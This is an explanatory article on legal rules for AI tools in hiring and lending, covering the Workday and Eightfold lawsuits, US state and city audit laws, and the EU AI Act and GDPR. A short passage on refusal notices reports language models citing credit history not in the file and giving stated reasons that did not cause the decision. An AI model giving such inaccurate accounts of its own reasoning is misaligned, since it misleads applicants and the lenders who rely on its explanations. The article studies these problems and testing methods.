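Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued Workday in February 2023. Workday sells software that employers use to collect and sort job applications. Mobley said he had applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used the software and had been rejected every time. He alleged that Workday's screening tools put Black, older and disabled applicants at a disadvantage.

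US discrimination laws mainly apply to employers, and Workday wasn't the employer. The court dismissed the first complaint because it didn't support any theory that would make Workday liable, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. Mobley then filed a more detailed complaint, and in July 2024 Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California accepted one of his theories in her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024).

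The federal laws define "employer" to include "any agent of" an employer. Lin held that a vendor can be an agent if employers hand it a job they would traditionally do themselves, such as rejecting applicants. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to filter out everyone over 40, she explained, the company that makes the spreadsheet isn't an agent, because it plays no part in choosing whom to hire. Workday's tools allegedly do take part, by recommending some candidates and rejecting others.

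She also described a vendor that secretly designs its tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer would be liable for intentional discrimination only if it knew about this, so apparently nobody would be liable if the employer didn't know and the vendor weren't liable as an agent.

The judge made these rulings at a stage when she had to assume that the complaint's allegations were true and decide whether they stated a plausible claim. Lin pointed to the number of rejections and their timing, including one that arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after Mobley applied. Another company rejected him for a job much like the one he was already doing there as a contractor. But she dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination, because knowing that a tool harms one group is not the same as intending that harm. Mobley can ask to revive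 that claim if he finds evidence of intent.

An employer that wrote its own prompt for a general-purpose model such as Claude or ChatGPT would still be responsible, but it is less clear whether the model's developer would be liable too. The developer is more like the spreadsheet company because it didn't build the model to screen applicants. But unlike a spreadsheet, the model recommends whom to reject.

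### What a hundred rejections can prove

Mobley's record sounds damning, but most job applications fail. Employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday's recruiting software in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, according to the plaintiffs' figures in Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). That is about one offer for every 13 applications. If every application had the same independent chance of success, the probability of 100 failures in a row would be

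$$\left(1 - \frac{27}{356}\right)^{100} \approx 0.0004$$

or about one in 2,700. Among a million people who each sent 100 applications, nearly 400 would get no offers by luck alone. The true number would be higher, because some people repeatedly apply for jobs that suit them poorly. A hundred rejections are a good reason to investigate the software, but they don't show that it is biased.

### From one applicant to 15,000

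In May 2025, Lin allowed Mobley to invite other applicants aged 40 and over to join his age claim. The *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) describes one of the disputed tools, Candidate Skills Match, which extracts skills from a job posting and an application, compares them, and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Workday argued that it doesn't recommend anyone, but Lin couldn't see how these grades differed from an assessment of applicants.

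The judge reasoned that the main question, whether the system disadvantages people over 40, has the same answer for everyone in the group. The standard for grouping applicants at this stage was low, and the only immediate effect was that other applicants would receive notice of the case. She could still break up the group once both sides had gathered evidence.

Lin has since made two more rulings that widen the case:

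- In March 2026, she held that job applicants, and not only employees, can bring disparate impact claims under the federal age discrimination law. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere have held the opposite, as HR Dive (2026) reported, so this ruling may not survive an appeal.
- On June 22, 2026, she let claims under California law proceed even for applicants who live in other states, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, add that Workday can be directly liable under that law, whether or not its customers are.

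The June ruling also allowed a cancer survivor with asthma to argue that the software uses proxies for illness, such as a gap in employment, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). Lin dismissed a claim of bias against Asian Americans only because the plaintiffs hadn't asked permission to add it.

On September 14, 2026, the plaintiffs asked Judge Lin to certify the case as a class action covering race, sex, age and disability. Workday opposed this on November 10 and asked her to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people have joined. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that each employer decides which features to switch on and whom to reject, and that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the 15,000. Workday also says that the plaintiffs'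 expert didn't analyse age, because the data contain no ages, and gave no opinion on what caused the rejections. Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

One of Workday's arguments is weaker than it looks. Workday says the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at the 112 employers that used a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that didn't. But when over 90% of applications fail everywhere, individual accounts will sound alike even if the feature lowers older applicants' chances. A better test would compare how often older and younger applicants advance with the feature on and off. Suppose 10% of older applicants and 12% of younger ones advance where it is off, compared with 8% and 12% where it is on. The feature would then appear to widen the gap in favour of younger applicants by 2 percentage points. Graduation dates could be used to roughly estimate the missing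 ages.

Workday denies the claims and says that its technology looks only at job qualifications, not at race, age or disability. But details in an applicant's qualifications could still act as proxies for race and age. Mobley's résumé gives his college, the historically Black Morehouse, and his graduation year, 1995.

### Is an applicant's score a consumer report?

Applicants who sue over bias first have to find out how software treated them. Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued the hiring software company Eightfold on January 20, 2026, to establish a right to that information, and they don't have to prove that Eightfold's scores are biased. They allege that the company secretly compiled files on applicants and scored their "likelihood of success" from 0 to 5, according to the National Law Review's *AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports* (2026).

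The case rests on the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a 1970 law that also covers background checks on job applicants. If a company's report on an applicant counts as a "consumer report", the employer must disclose that it will obtain one and must get the applicant's written permission. Before rejecting anyone because of the report, the employer must give them a copy. The reporting company must let people see their files and must investigate errors they dispute.

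In a motion to dismiss filed in April, Eightfold argues that the law doesn't apply because employers use its software internally to analyse information that candidates provide (MLex, *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case*, 2026). The plaintiffs allege that Eightfold also draws on unverified information from third parties. This disagreement could decide the case, because a score based only on an applicant's résumé looks like part of the employer's own assessment, while a file assembled from other sources looks much more like a background check.

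The case is now in federal court, which apparently had not ruled on the motion by early December. The plaintiffs lost some official support in May 2025, when the CFPB withdrew dozens of documents, including 2024 guidance that treated hiring scores and background files from outside companies much as the plaintiffs do. The withdrawal didn't change the law, and the court can still agree with the guidance's reasoning.

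The law allows damages of $100 to $1,000 for each wilful violation, according to the National Law Review. With a million applicants and one violation each, damages would total $100 million to $1 billion. If the plaintiffs won, applicants could correct errors, such as a job the software had missed. An individual applicant still couldn't tell whether their score was biased, because it doesn't show what they would have scored under another name.

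### Why lenders have to give reasons

ECOA already requires lenders to tell refused applicants why they were refused, or that they can ask for the reasons, usually within 30 days of a completed application. Under the CFPB's regulation, lenders must give the specific, principal reasons. Citing "internal standards" or a score below the cut-off isn't enough. According to the official commentary, the reasons must describe factors the lender actually considered, and listing more than four is unlikely to help the applicant.

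In 2022 and 2023, the CFPB published two circulars applying these rules to complex algorithms. They explain that a lender can't excuse a vague notice by saying it doesn't understand its own model, and can't tick the nearest reason on a standard form if the real one isn't listed. The duty to give specific reasons comes from the statute and the regulation, and would remain without the circulars. The 2026 rule that removed disparate impact from the regulation dealt with other provisions.

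A language model can write a refusal that looks specific but breaks these rules. In the mortgage audit by Agarwal and colleagues, models sometimes cited credit history that wasn't in the file, gave the vague reason "other", or listed more than four reasons.

A harder problem is a stated reason that is true of the applicant but didn't cause the refusal. If the real cause was a detail missing from the model's explanation, such as the formal language that Arcuschin and colleagues identified, a notice that cites the applicant's debts would be inaccurate even if the debts are high.

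A lender can test a model's stated reason for refusing a loan by changing the factor it cites. Suppose a model refuses an applicant whose debt payments take up 48% of their income and lists that ratio as the reason. The lender lowers the ratio to 30%, leaves everything else the same, and submits the file several times. If the model still refuses, the ratio alone wasn't decisive. The lender should then change the other factors, separately and together, because two problems may each be enough for a refusal. This takes many runs per applicant, and it can miss a factor that nobody thinks to change.

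A lender is safer using the language model to extract facts from documents and basing the decision on a conventional credit score. The lender can then calculate how many points the applicant lost on each factor and report the factors with the largest losses. It still has to check that the model extracted the facts correctly.

### The Earnest settlement

In July 2025, the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle the Massachusetts attorney general's claims about its automated underwriting and refusal notices. Earnest denied wrongdoing, and no court ruled on the claims. The lender used conventional models, not language models.

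The attorney general alleged that Earnest had used the average default rate at an applicant's college to assess loan applications, which put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage. This is similar to judging borrowers by their neighbourhood. Earnest also allegedly rejected some applicants automatically because of their immigration status, failed to test its models for disparate impact, and sent some people inaccurate reasons for refusal.

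The settlement requires Earnest to adopt written rules for its models and to test the models regularly for unfair results. The state reached the settlement less than three months after President Trump told federal agencies to make disparate impact a low priority.

### What states and cities require

State and city rules for hiring differ mainly in whether they make employers test their systems, explain decisions or simply avoid discriminatory results.

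| Place | Status in December 2026 | What the rules require | Bias testing required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City | Enforced since July 2023 | Publish the results of a yearly independent audit and notify candidates in advance | Yes |
| Illinois | In force since January 2026 | Tell applicants about the use of AI, and avoid AI that has a discriminatory effect or uses postcodes as a proxy | No |
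| California | In force since October 2025 | Avoid discriminatory automated systems and keep their data for four years | No, but testing can support a defence |
| Colorado | Due on January 1, 2027 | Notify people, explain adverse outcomes, correct errors and offer human review | No |

New York City has the most demanding law on paper. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports fines of up to $1,500 per violation per day. But the law covers only tools that replace or "substantially assist" human decisions, and the city interprets this narrowly. An employer can conclude that it needs no audit if its recruiters give a tool's score no more weight than other factors.

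Few employers seem to have published an audit report. In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The researchers couldn't tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because an outsider can't see whether an employer uses a tool the law covers.

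The city has hardly looked for violations. It received only two complaints in the law's first two years of enforcement, according to a December 2025 audit by the New York State comptroller. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies. Relying on complaints makes little sense, since a candidate who never receives a notice has no reason to complain.

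Illinois and California put less weight on paperwork and more on results. An Illinois employer can be liable for a discriminatory effect it didn't intend. California's rules let a court consider whether an employer tested for bias, how well it tested, and what it did about the results. This gives employers a reason to test, but a bad result they ignored could count against them. Mills describes a Connecticut law that took effect on October 1, 2026, as barring employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims.

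### Colorado's second attempt

Colorado passed a much broader law in 2024 that would have required companies to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination by high-risk AI systems. Governor Jared Polis signed a law replacing it on May 14, 2026, weeks before it was due to take effect (Morrison Foerster, 2026).

The new law covers automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions about people, including decisions on jobs, credit and education, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) compares the new rights to those in the Fair Credit Reporting Act. Rejected job applicants in Colorado would therefore get something close to what Kistler and Bhaumik are suing for, without having to show that a score is a consumer report.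 But the new law drops most of the earlier act's requirement that companies look for bias themselves.

The January date depends on the state attorney general finishing the necessary rules in time, according to Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026). A lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has also put enforcement on hold. LawFuel reports that xAI will have 28 days after the state completes its rules to ask for an injunction, and that the hold lasts until 14 days after the court decides. The law could therefore be in force for some time before anyone enforces it.

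### Can Washington override the states?

The federal government has tried to stop state AI laws in Congress and in court. A budget bill would have banned enforcement of these laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99–1 in July 2025 to remove the ban. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. The Justice Department later joined xAI's suit against Colorado's original law, according to Enterprise DNA.

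An executive order can't cancel a state law. The federal government has to persuade a court that the law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute, or persuade Congress to pass a statute that overrides it. Winning in court is difficult for hiring laws, because Title VII expressly leaves state discrimination laws in place unless they require or allow something Title VII forbids.

Trump's order argued that Colorado's original law might force AI models to give false results to avoid unequal outcomes. This concern is reasonable for an accurate credit score, because a lender may have to depart from the score to equalise approval rates. The argument is weak when a model scores the same résumé differently after only the name is changed, because at least one of those scores must be wrong, and removing the difference needn't make the model less accurate.

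### Would a required audit find the bias?

New York City's audits compare how real applicants fare, whereas most researchers use matched pairs. For a tool that selects people, the auditor calculates the usual impact ratio. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor first works out what share of each group scored above the median for everyone:

$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{share of the group above the median}}{\text{share of the highest-scoring group above the median}}$$

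The law sets no minimum ratio, but most of the effects researchers have measured would pass the four-fifths rule. For example, GPT-3.5-turbo, which favoured White names in the audit by Gao and colleagues, had a ratio of about 0.98.

Measuring at the median can also hide a gap at the employer's real cut-off. In the earlier example, two groups' average scores differed by a fifth of a standard deviation, and the ratio of their pass rates was 0.69 at a cut-off that only 10% of the higher-scoring group met. If the groups are equally large, about 46% of the lower-scoring group and 54% of the higher-scoring group score above the overall median, so the published audit would show a ratio of 0.85.

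Real applicants also differ in their qualifications, which can hide bias or look like it. If a model penalises Black names by 3 percentage points but the Black applicants to one employer are somewhat stronger, they may be selected at the same rate as other applicants. The law also allows auditors to pool data from several employers in some cases, which can hide gaps that run in opposite directions at different employers. It doesn't require comparisons by age or disability, so even a perfect audit would not have covered most of Mobley's claims.

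Selection rates can reflect the effect of proxies such as career breaks, which matched pairs miss. An employer needs both tests, but matched pairs find small effects of names with much less data. For an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point gap at the usual 0.05 threshold, when about half of applicants advance, the number of real applicants needed in each group is roughly

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}{0.02^2} \approx 9{,}800$$

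If changing the name alters the decision in 6% of pairs, the number of pairs needed is only

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 0.06}{0.02^2} \approx 1{,}200$$

None of the four sets of rules in the table requires the second test, though an employer with a few thousand old applications could run it in a day.

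## What does European law require?

The EU AI Act classifies software that evaluates job applicants, borrowers or university applicants as high-risk, but the duties for high-risk systems don't start until December 2, 2027. Until then, European applicants must rely mainly on data protection law, which restricts fully automated decisions, and on equality law.

The AI Act became law in 2024. It bans a few uses of AI and imposes special duties on a longer list of high-risk uses. Most of these duties fall on the provider, which develops a system and markets it under its own name. Others fall on the deployer, which uses the system professionally. A company that sells screening software is a provider, and an employer that uses it is a deployer.

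### Which systems are high-risk?

Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses, which include determining who gets into a school or university, recruiting or selecting workers, and evaluating people's creditworthiness or giving them credit scores (except to detect financial fraud). The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, explain how the Commission interprets this list. The final version was due by the end of 2026, according to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026), and doesn't seem to have appeared by early December. Even the final guidelines won't be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

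Classification depends on the use the provider intends, not on who makes the final decision. A provider therefore can't avoid the high-risk category just by requiring a person to approve every rejection. It can claim an exemption if the system only does one of the following:

- performs a narrow procedural task, such as finding duplicate applications
- improves work that a person has already finished, such as the wording of a text
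- checks completed human decisions for unusual patterns, without changing them unless a person properly reviews the case
- prepares material for a later assessment, for example by translating or indexing documents

None of these exemptions covers a system that profiles people. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their reliability, finances or performance at work. Predicting from applicants' CVs how well they would do a job is profiling, but grouping them by age isn't necessarily. The exemptions therefore exclude nearly every tool that scores, ranks or recommends individual applicants, even if the vendor calls the score preparatory.

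The table gives some of the Commission's examples.

| Field | High-risk | Exempt or outside the list |
|---|---|---|
| Admissions | Assigning pupils to schools by address and family details; assessing who qualifies for a scholarship | Sorting applications by level of study; answering questions about entry requirements |
| Hiring | Ranking CVs; scoring interview answers; giving applicants a risk score after a background check | Scheduling interviews; confirming a professional licence in an official register |
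| Lending | Creating a credit score for a mortgage or consumer loan | Detecting forged documents; valuing the property that secures a loan |

Providers decide for themselves whether an exemption applies, but they must record their reasons and register the system in an EU database. The Commission proposed dropping the registration requirement in 2025, but Parliament and the member states kept it in a simpler form, according to the law firm Cooley. Without registration, authorities would struggle to find systems that providers had wrongly exempted.

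### A CV sorter, a chatbot and a credit score

The Commission would exempt from the high-risk category a tool that extracts degrees and past jobs from CVs and puts them in a searchable database. If the vendor adds a list of the top five candidates or labels such as "high fit", the tool becomes high-risk, even if recruiters can ignore the labels. The vendor can't avoid this classification by selling the extraction and the ranking as separate modules, because the Commission would assess them together.

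A tool that summarises CVs is harder to classify. The Commission would exempt a system that summarises medical reports for officials who decide on healthcare benefits, provided the officials also check the relevant information in the reports. A tool that writes factual CV summaries might be exempt on the same condition. But the summaries that Nghiem and colleagues tested also evaluated how well the candidate suited the job, so a tool that writes summaries like these would probably be high-risk.

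The rules are least clear for a recruiter who pastes ten CVs into a general chatbot and asks it to rank them. In its general principles for classification, the European Commission says that a general-purpose system counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service isn't enough if the provider's advertising promotes them. A policy that allows recruiters to rank applicants as long as a person checks the result presumably isn't enough either, because human review doesn't change the classification.

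If the chatbot's provider clearly excludes ranking applicants, an employer that uses it for ranking may take on the provider's duties. Those duties apply to anyone who changes a general system's intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. The employer would then have to document and test a model that it didn't build and can't inspect. It isn't clear whether writing a prompt is enough to change a system's purpose, and the Commission is preparing separate guidelines on these responsibilities. Until the guidelines appear, an employer would be wise not to let recruiters rank applicants with a chatbot whose provider forbids it.

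Credit scoring is the simplest of the three cases. It is high-risk even if a credit agency calculates the score and a bank makes the lending decision. But the high-risk category excludes some lending software, including tools that assess loans for holidays and tools that only set a loan's price.

The exclusion for pricing could matter a great deal. In the mortgage experiment by Bowen and colleagues, GPT-4 approved Black and White applicants equally often but set higher interest rates for Black applicants. A lender that used such a model only to set rates, after a separate program had approved the loans, would apparently fall outside the high-risk rules. The rules would apply if one system both approved the loans and set the rates.

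### What providers have to do

A provider must meet most of its obligations before it sells a high-risk system. It must identify the risks to people's rights, reduce them, and repeat this process for as long as the system is in use. It must train and test the system on data that is relevant and sufficiently representative, and check that data for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination. The system must also be appropriately accurate, and the provider must tell customers how accurate it is.

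The system must automatically keep records that let someone trace how it was working. The provider must design it so that the person overseeing it can understand its limits, disregard its output and stop it. The design must also help that person stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on a machine. Given the evidence that people often follow a model's recommendations, an on-screen warning probably won't be enough.

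For hiring, admissions and credit scoring, providers check their own compliance. New York City's law on hiring tools, by contrast, requires an independent audit.

These duties are easier to meet for a model trained on a few thousand past loans than for a language model trained on much of the internet. A vendor that builds a screening tool on another company's model usually can't examine the training text, but it can still test the finished tool.

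### What employers, lenders and universities have to do

A deployer must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and normally keep the logs it generates automatically for at least six months. The deployer must also assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. If it controls the input data, it must make sure they are relevant and sufficiently representative.

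Deployers must also tell applicants when they use a high-risk system to make, or help make, decisions about them. An applicant seriously affected by such a decision can demand a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

Some deployers also have to assess the system's likely effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. This duty covers public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and lenders that use AI to evaluate people's creditworthiness. A public university and a bank would therefore need an assessment, but an ordinary private employer would not. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission is collecting comments until January 15, 2027, on a draft template for these assessments.

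### How the date moved

The rules for Annex III systems were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which took effect on July 27, postponed them by 16 months.

If a system is already on the market by December 2027, the rules will apply to it only once its design changes significantly. Cooley explains that this exemption covers a whole type and model of product, so a vendor can keep selling new copies of an unchanged one. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design hasn't changed.

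Vendors of language-model tools may not keep this exemption for long, because they often replace the underlying model. Different models give the same candidate very different scores, so a replacement can change who passes. Replacing the model therefore looks like a significant change in design, but the Act doesn't say how large a change has to be to count as significant.

A lack of technical standards was one of the main reasons for the delay. A provider that follows an official "harmonised" standard is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. The Commission requested these standards in 2023, but the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

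The standards bodies have since finished one standard, EN 18286. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as covering quality management, meaning the procedures a provider uses to run its work. It became official on October 14, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The other standards were still in development later that month. A vendor can therefore follow an official standard for organising its compliance work, but there is not yet one for testing its data for bias.

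### Using sensitive data to find bias

An employer can't compare selection rates by ethnicity without knowing or estimating its applicants' ethnicity. EU data protection law generally forbids organisations to process data on ethnicity, health, religion or sexual orientation unless an exception applies. The original AI Act made an exception for providers of high-risk systems who needed the data to detect and correct bias. The amending law extends this exception to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of other AI systems. The extended exception already applies, unlike the duties for high-risk systems.

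The change lets organisations use sensitive data to look for bias only under strict conditions. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that they must first consider less sensitive or synthetic data. If neither will work, they must limit access to the sensitive data, restrict sharing and delete the data promptly. The change doesn't require anyone to look for bias.

A paired audit doesn't require any real person's ethnicity, because the auditor invents the names. An employer that only wants to know whether its model responds to names would therefore struggle to show that it needs sensitive data. It would have a much stronger case if it wanted the data to find proxies, which a paired audit misses. Checking for gaps by sex or age was already easier, because neither is in the specially protected category.

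### Decisions without a person

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Examples in its preamble include recruitment without human intervention and the automatic refusal of an online credit application. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. If the decision is based on a contract or consent, the person can obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

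A lender might try to avoid these rules by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. The Court of Justice made this harder in a 2023 case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving information about her from SCHUFA, which argued that it only produced scores and that lenders made the decisions. The Court ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the agency could deny having made a decision, while the lender might not know how the score worked.

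The same reasoning could apply to a vendor that scores job applicants, if recruiters almost always reject those with low scores. The Court doesn't seem to have ruled on hiring software, so it is unclear how often a recruiter has to depart from the scores before the decision counts as the recruiter's own. An employer should at least record how often its recruiters do so.

In February 2025, the Court ruled on what people can learn about such decisions. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated check found her credit inadequate. The Court held that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of how the check had used her personal data. Telling her how different data would have changed the result might be enough, but giving her a complicated formula would not. If the company that ran the check claims that the details are a trade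 secret, it must give them to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much she may see.

A lender that uses a language model could produce this kind of explanation by rerunning the application with one fact changed, which is also a way to test a stated reason for refusal. Unlike the GDPR's right to an explanation, the AI Act's will also cover decisions in which a person plays a real part.

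Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned emotion recognition in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical and safety reasons, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. The ban applies to emotions inferred from biometric data, such as a face or voice. An employer therefore generally can't use software to judge a candidate's enthusiasm from a video interview, but this particular ban doesn't cover a model that judges it from a transcript.

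### Direct and indirect discrimination

EU equality law covers decisions made by people or software. The main directives forbid racial discrimination in employment, education and lending, and sex discrimination in employment and lending. They forbid discrimination by age, disability, religion or sexual orientation mainly in employment. A newer directive on consumer credit, which member states were due to apply from November 20, 2026, extends protection on these grounds to many consumer loans, but not to mortgages. National laws often provide more protection.

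Treating someone worse because of a protected trait is direct discrimination. A model seems to do this if it rejects a CV with a Turkish name but accepts the same CV with a German one. The employer would probably not escape liability by showing that it didn't intend to discriminate, because the Court of Justice ruled in 1990 that a job applicant who suffers sex discrimination doesn't have to prove the employer was at fault. US courts have not settled whether a similar reaction to a name counts as intentional discrimination.

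Indirect discrimination in European law is the counterpart of disparate impact in US law. It occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts one group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. If a model rejected women more often than men because it marked down career breaks, the employer would have to show that the penalty helps it choose good workers and that no less harmful method would achieve this.

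Once applicants establish facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to prove that it didn't discriminate. But those facts are hard to get. In 2012, the Court ruled that a rejected applicant had no right under the equality directives to learn whether the employer had hired someone else. It added, however, that a court could take into account an employer's refusal to disclose any information. An employer that refuses to say anything about how its software scored an applicant may therefore weaken its defence.

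### What changed in the United Kingdom

The UK has no equivalent of the EU's AI Act, though British vendors that sell in the EU must comply with it. The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the restrictions on automated decisions. Since February 2026, organisations have generally been able to make significant decisions by software alone without relying on a contract, a specific law or explicit consent. Stricter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data such as health or ethnicity.

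Organisations must still tell people about these decisions and let them comment, contest the result and obtain human intervention. The new law treats a decision as solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved, so a recruiter who approves every rejection without looking shouldn't count as meaningfully involved. A British employer can now automate rejections more easily than an EU employer, but the Equality Act 2010 still forbids direct and indirect discrimination.

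### Was the delay justified?

In its proposal, the European Commission argued that the lack of standards and delays in setting up national authorities would make compliance much more expensive. It wanted to link the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards or other support, but lawmakers chose fixed dates. Without standards, a small vendor has to guess how representative its data must be and may learn it guessed wrong only when an authority investigates. Applying the rules before authorities are ready could also produce a lot of paperwork and little enforcement, as happened with New York City's audit law.

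Several of the postponed duties don't depend on technical standards. Before the standards exist, an employer can tell applicants that software is scoring them and give a trained recruiter the authority to overrule it, and a vendor can run a paired audit. Lawmakers could have delayed the technical requirements for providers and kept the duty to inform applicants on its original date.

The delay will also have effects after December 2027, because vendors have 16 more months to put systems on the market that won't have to comply until their design changes significantly. The standards might still be late, since the bodies writing them have already missed two deadlines. Data protection and equality law continue to protect applicants, but enforcement often depends on someone suspecting a problem and complaining, whereas the AI Act requires providers to look for problems before they sell a system.

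### No numerical test of fairness

The AI Act requires providers to look for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination and to take appropriate measures against them. It doesn't define a fair result, set a maximum gap between groups, or set a minimum impact ratio. It also doesn't specify whether a credit score should be calibrated or produce equal approval rates when it can't do both.

The Commission's published method for assessing risks to rights in EU-funded AI research also avoids numeric scores. Rijo (2026), in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*, reports that researchers instead rate the likelihood and severity of harm to each right on four levels. They can't average the results across rights, so a low risk to privacy can't offset a high risk of discrimination.

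Equality law offers only rough guidance. In a 1999 case about a British rule that protected workers from unfair dismissal only after two years in a job, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met the requirement. The ratio was

$$\frac{68.9}{77.4} \approx 0.89$$

The Court of Justice said that this difference didn't appear large enough to show indirect sex discrimination, but added that a smaller difference could be enough if it persisted for a long time. The Court set no general threshold. The ratio would have passed the US four-fifths rule.

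There are good reasons not to set one threshold for every use. A fixed ratio could penalise an accurate credit score when groups have different default rates, while allowing a hiring model's scores to change with the applicant's name as long as the effect was small. But without an agreed measure, a vendor can run several tests and publish the result that makes its product look best. The remaining standards could reduce this problem without setting a threshold by requiring every vendor to report the same results, including a paired audit, selection rates for real applicants and error rates for each group.
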